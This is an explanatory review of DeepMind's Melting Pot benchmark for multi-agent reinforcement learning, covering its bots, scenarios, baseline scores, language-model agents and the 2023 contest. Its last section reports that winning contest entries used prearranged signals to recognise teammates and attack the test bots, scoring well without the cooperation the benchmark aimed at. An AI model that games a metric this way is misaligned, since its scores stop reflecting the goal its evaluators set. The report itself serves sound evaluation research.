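The researchers receive what Agapiou and colleagues call a substrate factory, a function that builds the game for any permitted list of roles. They can train on as many lists as they like, but they don't know which list a scenario will use. Both the mix of roles and the co-players can therefore be new to the agents at test time. Draws are still independent among players with the same role, so a fixed division of labour within a role remains risky.

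### How the designers make the bots

Building a new test environment by hand takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. But in a multi-agent game, a new set of co-players creates a new task in the same world. Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce many such co-players in three stages.

In the first stage, specification, the designers decide how a bot should behave and write a reward that teaches it to behave that way. The game software records events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designers can attach a reward to any event. In the team game Capture the Flag, their bots earned 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent who carried the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. Focal agents have a harder task because they have to learn from the image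 and the game's own reward.

In the second stage, the designers train the bots. Each bot has to behave as intended with focal agents it did not encounter in training, so they train it alongside some bots that are likely to resemble those agents. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, they trained specialists that collect only rock, only paper or only scissors together with "free" bots that received the game's normal reward. The free bots usually do not appear in the scenarios.

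The choice of training partners can shape a bot's behaviour. For one apple-harvesting scenario in version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues wanted aggressive visiting bots, so they trained bots that got no reward for zapping among others that did. The unrewarded bots became quick to zap. For a milder version of the same scenario, they penalised the bots for every zap, which taught them to avoid zapping. For the cooking games, they trained a skilled chef and took a semi-skilled apprentice from an earlier point in the same training run. They also included a cooking partner that never moves.

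A single reward can't easily describe some behaviour that depends on other players, such as cleaning the river only while others are cleaning. For these cases Melting Pot uses a "puppet", a neural network that receives its current goal as an extra input. During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following the current one. The puppet learns skills this way, such as finding its way to the river, but its strategy is a short hand-written script that sets the goals after training, with rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that behaviour".

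The third stage is quality control. The designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which a candidate bot plays with other fixed bots, usually a mix of ones it trained with and ones it did not. They reject candidates that fail to do what their training rewarded, such as a cleaning bot that doesn't clean. A bot that passes may still act strangely with future focal agents, because they may behave in ways that none of its test partners did.

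### Clean Up, from its rules to its scenarios

In Clean Up, each apple is worth 1 point to the player who eats it. Pollution builds up in a river at a constant rate, and apples in a nearby orchard grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, until they stop growing altogether. Players can remove a little pollution at a time, but only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also zap another player out of the game for 50 steps. Cleaning earns no points directly, and players who stay in the orchard benefit when others clean. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time.

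The table shows the nine scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe for version 2.0.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | What the bots do | What earns the focal players a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Clean most of the time and rarely eat | Eating and leaving the river to the bots |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Doing all the cleaning, ideally all at once |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Cleaning while the bots eat |
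| 3 | 3 | 4 | Alternate in the same way, but eat first | The same, without giving up on the bots early |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two others clean | Having at least two players clean some of the time |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean if at least three others clean | Having at least three players clean some of the time |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least three others clean | Having at least three players clean some of the time |
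| 7 | 2 | 5 | Clean if at least three others clean | Setting off the bots' cleaning once, then eating |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Like the bot in scenario 4, but starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps | Doing enough cleaning to keep the bot at work |

Scenario 0 tests whether agents clean out of habit. Its altruistic bots leave almost all the apples to the visitors, so a visitor that cleans the river wastes its time. In scenario 1, the three bots are free riders, so the four focal players have to support seven eaters. Their cooperation may collapse if they respond to the free riders by refusing to clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean together, so that the apples grow faster than the bots can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return.

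The two turn-taking scenarios differ mainly in how the episode starts. Self-play may produce agents that watch what the others do first and then settle on one job for good. In scenario 2, such an agent sees four players cleaning, decides that it can eat, and is still eating when the bots leave the river. In scenario 3, it sees four players eating. If it follows a rule such as "cooperate until someone defects, then never again", it will give up on partners who were about to start cleaning. A population that does well in only one of these scenarios probably relies too much on the opening moves.

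Reciprocators, which clean only if enough others do, can require subtle behaviour from the focal agents. In the 2021 version of scenario 6, the bot cleaned if at least two others were cleaning. When two of the six focal players cleaned, the bot joined them, making three cleaners, one more than ideal. A focal agent that kept count might then go back to the apples. With only one other player cleaning, the bot would leave too, and the one remaining cleaner can't keep the river clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the best available option is to accept three cleaners. To do this, the focal agents have to work out the bot's rule by watching it, or at least avoid acting on a rule that works among themselves.

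The description of scenario 7 is wrong or incomplete. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal population has to clean once at the start "with at least three individuals", after which the bots keep one another cleaning. But this scenario has only two focal players.

A high score in Clean Up is only loosely connected with cooperation. In scenario 0 the best policy is never to clean, and in scenario 7 it is to clean briefly and then leave the cleaning to the bots. Agapiou and colleagues point out that eating in scenario 0 is also best for the group, since the bots eat hardly any apples. The same behaviour towards people who cleaned the river and wanted apples would look like exploitation. A population that always eats would do well in scenario 0 but badly where the bots need others to clean first, and one that always cleans would never earn anything. To do well across all the scenarios,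 agents have to recognise different kinds of partner and respond differently to each.

### Limits built into the design

The agents train on the substrate before the test, often for a billion steps. Agapiou and colleagues designed the suite this way to isolate the effect of unfamiliar co-players. The score doesn't measure how agents would cope with a new map or changed rules, so an agent that had memorised every tile of the Clean Up river would not score lower for it. The first version also left out communication through language, turn-based games and games with realistic physics.

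The bots do not learn. A puppet reacts to events, but its rules stay the same from episode to episode. The altruists in Clean Up keep cleaning for visitors who never help, however often they meet them. Human partners would probably stop eventually, and agents that were still learning might too. Focal agents therefore risk only the kinds of retaliation that the designers wrote or trained into the bots.

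The choice of behaviours has the same effect as the share of stag hunters in the stag hunt example. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios contain reciprocators and one contains free riders, so a plain average over the nine gives reciprocators five times as much weight as free riders. Another designer could defend a different mix. Leibo and colleagues accept that a ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total. They also plan to build new bots from better agents as learning methods improve. That would keep the test difficult, but scores from before and after the change would not be comparable.

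The scenarios are public, so anyone can install the package, including the bots, and the software doesn't stop researchers from training agents directly in a test scenario. Leibo and colleagues did this on purpose to get a rough upper limit for the scores. The published descriptions also make it easier to fit an agent to the test. A programmer who has read that the turn-takers switch every 200 steps could write an agent that does the opposite. Researchers have to keep the bots out of training themselves, and Agapiou and colleagues rely on them not to cheat.

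Even careful researchers can find it hard to keep test scenarios from influencing training. Agapiou and colleagues used two measures to choose settings such as the learning rate, and one was the return of agents trained directly in test scenarios. The settings may therefore owe something to the test bots, even though the researchers did not use their ordinary agents' test scores. The effect is probably small, since they chose the settings on a limited set of substrates. The organisers of a 2023 contest dealt with this wider problem by keeping their scenarios secret until the contest was over.

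### Size, versions and upkeep

The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Version 2.0, released in November 2022, had over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, which reproduces the project's release notes, this version replaced all the earlier scenarios, bots and substrates. Many names stayed the same even where the bots' behavior changed. In Clean Up, for example, the 2021 turn-takers switched every 250 steps, and the 2021 reciprocators needed one fewer cleaner to join in than those in version 2.0. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, even if both are labeled "Clean Up, scenario 4".

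Smaller releases can matter too, so a published score is hard to interpret without the version number. Early fixes corrected bots that received the wrong time steps and puppets that shared their internal state. Version 2.3.0, released in June 2024, added the scenarios from the 2023 contest, but two had mistakes. One Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot, and one scenario in another game was an exact copy of the one next to it. Version 2.4.0 corrected the first and deleted the second.

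In 2021 DeepMind announced that it planned to maintain the suite and extend it in the coming years. The latest release listed in the package trackers Ecosyste.ms and DepScope, both under the title *dm-meltingpot*, is version 2.4.0, of 19 December 2024. The team has added no scenarios since those for the contest. The project is still open, and MeshKore's software directory entry *meltingpot* (2026) records activity in April 2026. Much of the recent work appears to be routine. Ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot* lists 48 proposed code changes over a year, mostly in 2025, and automated programs submitted 46 of them.

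## What different algorithms scored on Melting Pot

DeepMind published baseline scores with both versions of Melting Pot. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the 2021 scenarios, and Agapiou and colleagues tested updated versions of the same three on the 2022 scenarios. The scores show how ordinary methods performed at the time and are not upper limits. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they encourage researchers to run their own baselines. Other researchers have since tested agents built on language models in some of the same scenarios.

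### The algorithms and their training

A3C, the simplest of the three, is a standard reinforcement-learning method in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. V-MPO was newer and had the best results on many single-agent benchmarks. Only OPRE was built for games with several players. The upper level of its policy picks one of 16 "options", or ways of behaving, in response to what the other players are doing, and the lower level carries it out. During training, OPRE's critic also received the other players' observations.

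In the ordinary version of each algorithm, each agent learned from its own reward. For all but the zero-sum games, Leibo and colleagues also trained a "prosocial" version, in which every agent learned from the average reward of all the players.

Every agent trained for a billion steps. In 2021 each algorithm had one training run per substrate, with one agent for each player slot. A single run can't show how much a score depends on luck, such as which convention a group of agents settles on early. Agapiou and colleagues used three runs per substrate.

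Both teams added two reference agents to give rough lower and upper limits on the scores. The first acted at random, and the second, called an exploiter, trained for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself.

### High training scores and low test scores

Agents that scored well with their training partners often did badly with the bots. The table shows 2021 results for the two versions of OPRE. Each figure is the average return of the focal players, before any scaling.

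| Game | Co-players | OPRE, own reward | OPRE, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | Seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt | Seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Seven bots that defect for good after two defections | 46.8 | 7.5 |
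| Commons Harvest: Open | Training partners | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Familiar agents and two aggressive bots | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Familiar agents and six aggressive bots | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| Clean Up | Training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Clean Up | Familiar agents and four altruistic bots | 330.6 | 290.7 |
| Clean Up | Familiar agents and three free riders | 0.0 | 18.7 |

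The first two games belong to a family called "in the Matrix". Eight players walk around a map and collect items that stand for the choices in a classic game, such as "cooperate" and "defect". When one player zaps another, the software gives both players points based on the items they are carrying and the game's payoff table. A mixed collection counts as a mixed choice. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player carrying three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item would get ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5 points against a player carrying only "cooperate" items.

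Shared reward raised OPRE's training score in all four games. But in six of the eight tests with bots, the version whose agents each trained on their own reward did better. In the stag hunt, the shared-reward agents scored 41.6 with one another but only 2.4 among hare hunters, where random play scored 1.3.

Leibo and colleagues explain that the shared-reward agents learned only to cooperate in self-play, so defectors could exploit them. That fits the result with the hare hunters but doesn't explain the one with the stag hunters. A visitor that hunted stag should have done well with them, yet the shared-reward agents earned 16.4, less than half of what they earned with one another. They also did badly among seven cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where hardly anyone was exploiting them. One possible cause is that an agent paid from the group average loses little by leaving the interactions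 to others. Such an agent might do adequately with partners that approach it but earn very little among strangers that don't.

In Commons Harvest: Open, apples stop growing back in a patch once players have picked them all. Agents trained on their own reward earned about 16 each in training, while agents that moved at random earned 30. The trained agents had learned to pick apples quickly, which destroyed the supply. The shared-reward agents held back and earned four times as much, but holding back lowered their score when six bots took whatever they left.

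An agent can also score high with bots without having learned the game. In the two cooking substrates of 2021, every algorithm scored 0.0 in training because the agents never learned to cook. But a single A3C agent scored 252.2 when it joined three bots in one of these kitchens, because the bots cooked and the agent shared the reward. In the same kitchen, an agent that moved randomly scored 247.8, while V-MPO scored only 161.5.

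The universalization test exposed a different weakness. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions going. OPRE earned 237.9 in training and between 138 and 178 in the four scenarios with bots, but its return fell to 1.5 when copies of one OPRE agent filled every place. The agents had specialised, and none of them could keep the reactions going with only copies of itself.

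### Shared reward and its effect on the bots

Averaged over all the scenarios, the shared-reward agents did worse than the others in both 2021 and 2022. Both teams suggest that this is because it is hard to tell from a shared reward which agents contributed, and because a shared reward can produce "lazy agents" that collect reward while others work.

Clean Up was the main exception. All three algorithms scored 0.0 in training when each agent learned from its own reward, because no agent cleaned the river. When the agents shared rewards, A3C scored 36.9, OPRE 72.8 and V-MPO 188.6. Leibo and colleagues report that only the shared-reward versions learned policies significantly better than random. In the scenario with three free riders, the shared-reward versions earned between 3.5 and 28.4, and the own-reward versions earned nothing.

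The advantage of shared reward was less consistent where the bots did much of the cleaning, since an agent can do well there without having learned to clean. Among altruistic bots, A3C earned 380.3 with shared reward and 91.5 without it. But OPRE earned more without shared reward, both there and in the two scenarios with turn-taking bots.

In 2022 the shared-reward versions did best in more games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two of the Commons Harvest games. In 2021 they had mostly done badly in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Agapiou and colleagues had replaced the bots and changed the algorithms, so the scores don't show which change made the difference. Even so, a general statement such as "shared reward generalises badly in the prisoner's dilemma" would have been premature in 2021.

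The ranking also depends on whose reward is counted. For the 2021 agents, Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' rewards, leaving out zero-sum games and scenarios with too few bots. On average, the bots earned more alongside shared-reward agents than alongside agents trained on individual reward. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the shared-reward agents had not learned to do the work and so made poor partners.

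Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents' effect on the bots may indicate their effect on humans, so someone who plans to release agents among people might prefer the versions that came lower in the main ranking. But bots can gain either by cooperating or by taking advantage of a generous partner. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both are aggressive, the shared-reward agents greatly raised the bots' average return but slightly increased the inequality among them, probably because only some of the bots found one of these agents to cooperate with or exploit.

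### How the ranking changed between 2021 and 2022

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive ones such as King of the Hill. In that game, two teams of four fight over a hill, and a team gains a point for each step it controls the hill and loses one for each step the other team does. Against one team of bots, V-MPO averaged 627.8 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A3C averaged −895.0 and OPRE −942.4, which means the bots controlled the hill for almost the whole episode.

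The designers used V-MPO to train the bots in four of the six King of the Hill scenarios. In training, V-MPO agents may therefore have faced opponents that resembled the test bots more closely than the other agents' opponents did. This similarity can't fully explain V-MPO's scores, because its two best results came against bots trained with A3C.

A year later, the ranking, from best to worst, was ACB, V-MPO, OPRE. ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline) is the new name for A3C, which had previously ranked last and by then differed considerably from the published A3C algorithm.

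Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB gained from PopArt, a component that adjusts for the size of the rewards. Returns in the 2021 games ranged from under 5 in a coordination game to several hundred in Clean Up, and a network that learns well from small rewards may learn badly from large ones. PopArt rescales the network's estimates of future reward so that the same settings can work in every game. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, and its lead disappeared in 2022, when all three algorithms had it.

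The explanation is plausible, but the scenarios were also new and far more numerous, training ran on different hardware, and the researchers had to choose new settings for the agents. OPRE also received PopArt, yet it fell from second place to last. Agapiou and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including harder scenarios and the way their version of OPRE handled several opponents. In 2021 OPRE's critic received information about each co-player separately, but in 2022 it received an average over all of them, which may have hidden who was doing what. Running ACB with and without PopArt on the same scenarios would test the explanation directly.

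Whatever the cause, the common test ranked particular implementations. The 2021 scores could not show that V-MPO's learning rule was better than A3C's, because the two programs also differed in a component that is part of neither rule.

### Scaling by a random agent and an exploiter

To average results over games with such different rewards, both teams converted each return into a score between 0 and 1:

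score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest returns in a scenario are those of its worst and best agents, counting the random agent and the exploiter. The teams expected the random agent to score 0 and the exploiter 1, which often happened.

The exploiter sometimes failed, though. In the King of the Hill scenario where V-MPO earned 627.8, the exploiter had trained against exactly those bots and earned −991.1, slightly less than random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that a beginner facing strong opponents loses every time and learns little. In self-play, the opponents begin as weak as the learner and improve with it. The exploiter also did badly where several focal players had to cooperate, because each player learned only from its own reward.

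Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five were in Running with Scissors, the rock-paper-scissors game of the Matrix family, where they replaced it with an exploiter based on OPRE that did much better. In the other 11, the top of the scale is only the best result that any tested agent got, which makes the scaled scores look too high. In the free-rider scenario of Clean Up, for example, the exploiter earned 0.0 in 2021 and the shared-reward version of V-MPO earned 28.4. That 28.4 was scaled to a perfect score of 1, although the same agents earned 188.6 in training.

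This kind of scale also brings back a weakness of round-robin tournaments, because an algorithm's scaled score can depend on which others are in the table. If a later agent earned 100 in that Clean Up scenario, V-MPO's score would drop from 1 to 0.28 though its play hadn't changed. A fixed scale avoids this problem. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of the 2023 Melting Pot contest, reports that the contest scores used the range set by the 2022 baselines.

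The bottom of the scale was a problem in Coins, a game in which agents that don't cooperate earn about zero and agents that do can earn a large positive return. The random agent had a large negative return, far worse than any other agent's. The following invented numbers illustrate the problem.

| Agent | Raw return (invented) | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −100 | 0 |
| Never cooperates | 0 | 0.91 |
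| Cooperates some of the time | 5 | 0.95 |
| Best agent | 10 | 1 |

The agent that never cooperates scores 100/110, or 0.91, so it appears to have nearly mastered the game. The range from no cooperation to the best result covers less than a tenth of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues noticed the problem when all their algorithms got high scaled scores on Coins. They watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

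In the first scenario of the 2022 cooking games, the random agent did better than every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent bots while the trained agents interfered with them. Across the suite, the trained agents scored close to random in the cooking, Running with Scissors, and Capture the Flag games. They scored above random in most of the other games, but with much room for improvement.

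### Language models in the same scenarios

An agent built on a language model can play these scenarios without any training in the substrate. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang et al., 2024) tested such an agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, in 30 Melting Pot scenarios from four substrates. The agent used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and its prompts contained nothing about the bots' strategies.

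The agent tries to work out what kind of player it is facing. In the Matrix games, after each encounter, the language model proposes a hypothesis about the opponent in plain words, such as that it always plays rock. It then predicts the opponent's next choice from each of its leading hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis's value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it. Starting from zero, four correct predictions in a row raise the value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it passes the threshold on the fourth. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent starts looking for other explanations.

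For comparison, Cross and colleagues built three other agents on the same language model. ReAct reasons briefly before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how its last plan turned out, and PlanReAct makes a general plan first. The researchers also trained agents with PPO and took OPRE's scores from the 2022 baselines. The table gives plain averages over the scenarios in each substrate.

| Substrate (number of scenarios) | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
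|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors, two players (9) | 44.9 | 16.7 | 12.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running with Scissors, eight players (8) | 14.3 | 2.7 | −2.2 | about 0 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric (3) | 518.0 | 364.5 | 383.7 | 110.0 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two players (10) | 40.8 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest score in all nine scenarios of the two-player rock-paper-scissors game. In one scenario, the opponent is a bot that always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last choice, so the agent can win by predicting that move and playing what beats it. Hypothetical Minds scored 23.2 against this bot and PlanReAct scored 21.1, while all the other algorithms scored near or below zero.

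In the prisoner's dilemma, OPRE came first in eight of the ten scenarios. Hypothetical Minds won the other two, against a tit-for-tat player and against a defector that starts to cooperate if the agent punishes it. Cross and colleagues claim in their introduction that Hypothetical Minds significantly outperforms the reinforcement-learning baselines in every environment, which these figures contradict. Elsewhere they say it does so in three of the four. They suggest that OPRE wins because it collects items more efficiently, whereas Hypothetical Minds often walks across the map for an item when another is closer.

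Hypothetical Minds therefore beat OPRE in the games where the 2022 agents had scored close to random, and lost in the one game where those agents had learned something useful. Its wins in cooking were against a weak baseline. OPRE earned 21.5 with the skilled partner, and in that scenario random movement had beaten all the trained agents in the 2022 experiments.

### Text and ready-made actions

The agents in this comparison played under very different conditions. OPRE received images and had to discover the rules, and each of its actions was a single step, turn or zap. Hypothetical Minds received a text list of nearby objects and their coordinates, which a program had produced from the game's images. Its prompts contained the rules. It could give a command such as "move to this coordinate", and A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, worked out the steps. In the cooking game, hand-written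 code also labelled what the partner was doing, such as picking up a tomato.

A win over OPRE could come from any of these aids or from the language model's knowledge. The comparison with PlanReAct is more informative because PlanReAct had the same language model, text and commands, and lacked only the module for forming and testing hypotheses about other players. In the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, adding that module raised the average score from 12.8 to 44.9. Cross and colleagues also tried several versions of the module in the same nine scenarios. If those trials influenced the final design, the scenarios were not fully held out.

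The cooking scores don't all measure cooperation either. With a partner that never moved, Hypothetical Minds still earned 426.8, about two-thirds of the 628.3 it earned with a skilled partner. ReAct did better with the motionless partner (383.7) than with the skilled one (225.4). The language-model agents without the hypothesis module sometimes failed because they tried to add tomatoes to a pot already full. PPO, by contrast, earned 244.0 with the skilled partner and nothing with the motionless one, because in self-play it had learned to do only half the job.

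Each score for a language-model agent comes from only five episodes, each of which costs about $10 and takes about 45 minutes for Hypothetical Minds. With so few episodes, chance can affect the scores a lot. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, where the bot is a cooperator in some episodes and a defector in others, ReAct earned 57.9 and Hypothetical Minds earned 40.6. In the scenarios where the type of bot is fixed, both agents earned almost 80 from the cooperator and a little over 20 from the defector. The difference in their mixed-scenario scores would arise if ReAct had met the cooperator in three of its five episodes and Hypothetical Minds had met it in only one or two.

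Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, changed the test more heavily. Their agents, which used GPT-3.5 for most of their reasoning and GPT-4 to choose actions, played a custom version of Commons Harvest. They received text instead of images, had information about how apples grow, and could use commands such as "go to this position" and "immobilize this player". There were usually three agents and no bots. The researchers ran each set-up ten times and compared agents with different instructions.

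Agents without an assigned personality scored highest, followed by those told to be selfish, and agents told to be cooperative scored lowest. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to how agents used the zapping beam, which removed a player for five steps. The "cooperative" agents seldom used it, even when zapping was the only way to stop another player from destroying the apple trees. The instructions barely changed how often agents went for the last apple on a tree. When all three agents learned at the start that one of them, Pedro, was selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, so they could apparently act on such information when it was supplied.

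In one set-up, two language-model agents faced two bots from an official scenario. The bots earned more on average despite making only one move for every two by an agent, but in half of the runs at least one agent did better than one of the bots. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. Mosquera and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the agents or the bots destroyed more trees. These results are not comparable with the official baselines because the bots were slower, the number of players was different and the map was custom.

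Both studies used models that are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current language models would do. Model quality mattered in the tests by Cross and colleagues, where GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in every game in which they tested it.

### Studies that use the games for other purposes

Researchers also use Melting Pot's substrates for tests other than the official scenarios. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six games, including Clean Up, Chicken and the stag hunt, and trains agents on five before testing them on the sixth. This measures whether skills carry over to new rules and rewards, which the official scenarios don't test, so its scores can't be compared with scores on those scenarios.

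*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma to test whether a single trained policy can play ten distinct characters. After a million training steps, the right character could be identified from an agent's behaviour 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The agents in the DeepMind baselines trained for a thousand times as long. The identification rates show that the characters behave differently from one another, but they don't measure how well any of them plays with unfamiliar players.

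Baseline scores have influenced which games researchers pick. In a study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers considered 37 Melting Pot games that aren't zero-sum and chose the three in which previously tested models had differed least and the one in which they had differed most. An explicit rule makes the choice easier to check, but as with the StarCraft maps, a different selection could produce a different ranking.

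## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and its winning entry

The test's designers produced DeepMind's baselines, but in 2023 outside teams could enter their own agents in a contest for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, ran the contest. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs. In two of the four games, its agents used prearranged movements to recognise one another, and in one of those two they attacked everyone else.

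### Games, scoring and phases

Each team submitted one population for each of four substrates. The substrates were Clean Up with seven players, Allelopathic Harvest with sixteen, Territory: Rooms with nine, and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma from the Matrix family.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) describes the rules of Territory. Players claim sections of wall by touching them or painting them with a claiming beam, and each claimed section gives its owner rewards at random times. A zapping beam permanently destroys any section it hits twice. It can also remove a player for the rest of the episode, which frees that player's walls for others to claim.

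Teams could build their agents however they liked. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* only prohibited agents from connecting to outside resources during a test. Agents had no communication channel, but they could signal through actions that other players could see.

The score for each scenario was the focal per-capita return, rescaled so that the worst 2022 baseline got 0 and the best got 1. Teams could score above 1 or below 0. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the final score was calculated by averaging the scenario scores within each substrate, then averaging the results for the four substrates.

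| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Each team could put up to three entries into the final, and its best one counted. A later analysis of the contest data, *Beyond the high score*, reports that eight of the weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario in the final.

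The ranking does not seem to be due to luck. The confidence intervals of the top twelve teams overlapped very little. The order also held when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the scores moved closer together.

### The gap between the goal and the score

Trivedi and colleagues informally define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many partners. They measure social welfare as the total return of all players, including the bots, but the contest score doesn't count the bots' returns.

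The organisers tried to close this gap by using only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, made the stronger claim that agents must behave cooperatively to get a high per-capita return. The choice of scenarios does not guarantee this, because a scenario in which an agent can do well by cooperating may also allow it to do better by other means.

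### How the winning agents worked

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each substrate. The programs read the image, planned routes with breadth-first search (a standard method for finding the shortest path), and avoided squares that a bot could zap.

In Territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the claiming beam. A neighbour that did not perform the same sequence had to be a bot. At the start an agent could usually see only four of the eight other players, so agents that met later identified themselves by firing the claiming beam at first sight. Bots could happen to fire the same beam, but an agent needed this greeting at most eight times, once per other player, so the program treated any player that fired more than eight times as a bot.

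Each agent then claimed the nearest wall that was free or belonged to a bot. It stayed in its own room until step 70, or earlier if a bot came in, and then broke through walls to reach more territory. When an agent could reach a bot, it tried to get close enough to zap it. Players have to wait between shots, so the program tracked when each bot had last fired and attacked during that delay. An agent that was injured or had just fired retreated to the point farthest from any bot in sight.

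In Clean Up, all the focal agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others became harvesters. One cleaner left the river if it had seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other left if it had seen at least three. Each cleaner also left if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, and went back to cleaning after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple. Agents that failed to reach the wall in time became extra cleaners.

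Under these rules, the cleaners adapt to their partners. Among four altruistic bots, both cleaners see a crowded river and go to eat apples. Among free riders, they see only each other in the water and keep cleaning. The line also avoids the penalty that Leibo and colleagues built in for teams with a fixed division of labour. All the agents run the same program and divide the work by where they stand, so it does not matter which of them the software picks.

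The other two programs did not depend on signals. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents ate ripe berries, replanted others as red and zapped any green player within range. The team also submitted a version that favoured green. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents collected red items, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red. After collecting two of either colour, they sought out the nearest available player, whether bot or teammate.

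Trivedi and colleagues attribute the programs' success largely to repeated refinement. The developers watched a program play different scenarios, found a weakness and adjusted its rules. This worked because the games have fairly intuitive rules. Trained models might have had the advantage in a game that is harder for a person to understand.

### Learned entries and the same idea

The organisers had assumed that reinforcement-learning entries would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not considered hand-written entries. They found that hand-written and rule-based entries did particularly severe harm to the bots. But several other teams' descriptions show that they had similar ideas about Territory.

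| Team | Method | Approach to Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Recognise teammates by a signal and attack bots |
| rookie | Neural network plus hand-written strategies | Recognise teammates by a signal and take over other players' territory |
| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning with an altered reward | Reward of 1 for removing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall |
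| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Defend a room at first, then invade others from step 200 |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning with an altered reward | Reward for zapping others, with penalties for using the beams and for being zapped |

The runner-up was rookie, the team of Qin and colleagues. Its agents used one neural network to recognise objects in the image and another to estimate the value of each action. They learned from the group's total reward through the value-decomposition method VDN. In Territory, the agents first painted only the middle of the walls on their four sides, so that they could recognise one another. Qin and colleagues write that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive".

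This aggression towards bots can't have come from experience with them, because Qin and colleagues list the training group for Territory as one focal agent and no others. The agent could learn to claim walls, but the rule for telling teammates from outsiders had to come from the hand-written strategy. The entry therefore combined learning and programming, so a ban on fully hand-written agents would not have excluded it.

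The same team also wanted its agents to signal in Allelopathic Harvest by turning blue, an unpopular colour, so that they would not zap one another by mistake. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day, so it did badly in this game.

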